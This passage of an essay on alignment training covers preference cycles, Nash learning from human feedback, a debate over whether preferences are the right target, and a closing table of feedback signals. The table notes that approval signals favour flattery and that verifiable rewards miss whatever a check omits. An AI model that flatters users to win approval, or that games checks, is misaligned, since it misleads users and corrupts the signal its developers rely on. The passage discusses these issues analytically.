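Two of the three prefer the friendly email to the formal one, two prefer the formal email to the funny one, and two prefer the funny email to the friendly one. No set of rewards can fit these preferences, because the friendly email would need a higher reward than itself. Nash learning from human feedback avoids the problem by predicting which response would win each comparison, then looking for a policy that no other policy beats on average. In this example, without a KL penalty, that policy writes each email a third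 of the time. In one summarisation test, summaries from a model trained with this method beat those of an RLHF model 59.8% of the time. The method handles the cycle but still trains the policy to please the majority, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) adds that even methods designed for diverse opinions treat the values behind them as uniform and unchanging.

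The best reply is that setting standards also involves preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected to negotiate and agree on the standards, and people who negotiate are expressing preferences about how an assistant should behave. On this view, the proposal amounts to giving more weight to people's considered preferences about assistants in general than to their passing preferences about one response. Developers also have a practical reason to keep collecting preferences. IEAI (2026), a brief from an AI ethics institute in Munich, points out that preferences let them assign values to options and connect those values to abstract principles.

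Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept much of this. They think a learned reward is fine for narrow tasks such as planning a trip, where people usually know how to trade cost against comfort. They also say RLHF already works roughly as they recommend. Annotators usually judge whether a response is helpful, harmless or truthful rather than report what they would like for themselves, so the model learns an approximation of those standards. The InstructGPT paper nonetheless described its target as "the stated preferences of a specific group of people".

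The reply weakens the claim that preferences are the wrong target, but people can still want something without having a good reason for it, and this affects which data to use. An annotator following guidelines can mark a refusal as the better response, while a user who wanted the harmful answer will praise the model for giving it, as Liu and colleagues saw in real chats. Behaviour is good evidence of one person's taste in emails, but explicit judgements are better evidence of what an assistant should refuse to write. Those judgements could be written principles instead of comparisons.

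### Which signal for which job

The narrow claim is therefore false if it means that every training run needs new comparisons from annotators. It is harder to say whether developers could do without comparisons altogether. Many of the experiments that avoid them use GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or another commercial model to write demonstrations or judge the results, and comparisons presumably helped train those models. A convincing test would start from a model with no preference training and use only human demonstrations, edits, checks and principles. People would also judge the results, including their safety.

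Until someone runs that test, the practical choice is which signals to combine:

| Signal | What it reveals | Cost | Main bias | Where it has worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators' comparisons | Which of two outputs better meets a standard | Paid time for every label | Judges can miss errors in polished text | General chat assistants |
| Demonstrations | One good way to do the task | High on request, low for existing work | Few bad examples, and limited by the writer's skill | Personal style, tool use, arithmetic |
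| User edits | What was wrong with a draft, and one way to fix it | Almost none where people edit anyway | People stop at good enough, and add facts the model lacked | Translation, simulated email and summary tasks |
| Replies in chat | What a response got wrong | Little to collect, more to filter | Often vague, and may be a new request | Small gains from real chats, larger ones from simulated users |
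| Accepting, copying or keeping | Whether an output was useful at the time | Almost none | Ignoring an output may not mean disliking it | Code suggestions and coding agents |
| Thumbs and hearts | Whether a user felt like approving | Almost none | Favours flattery and cheerful goodbyes | Raising the rate of hearts, at some cost to helpfulness |
| Verifiable rewards | Whether an answer passes a check | Writing the check | Ignores everything the check leaves out | Mathematics and code |
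| Written principles | The standard itself | Cheap to write, hard to agree on | Depends on how the model interprets them | Making assistants less harmful |
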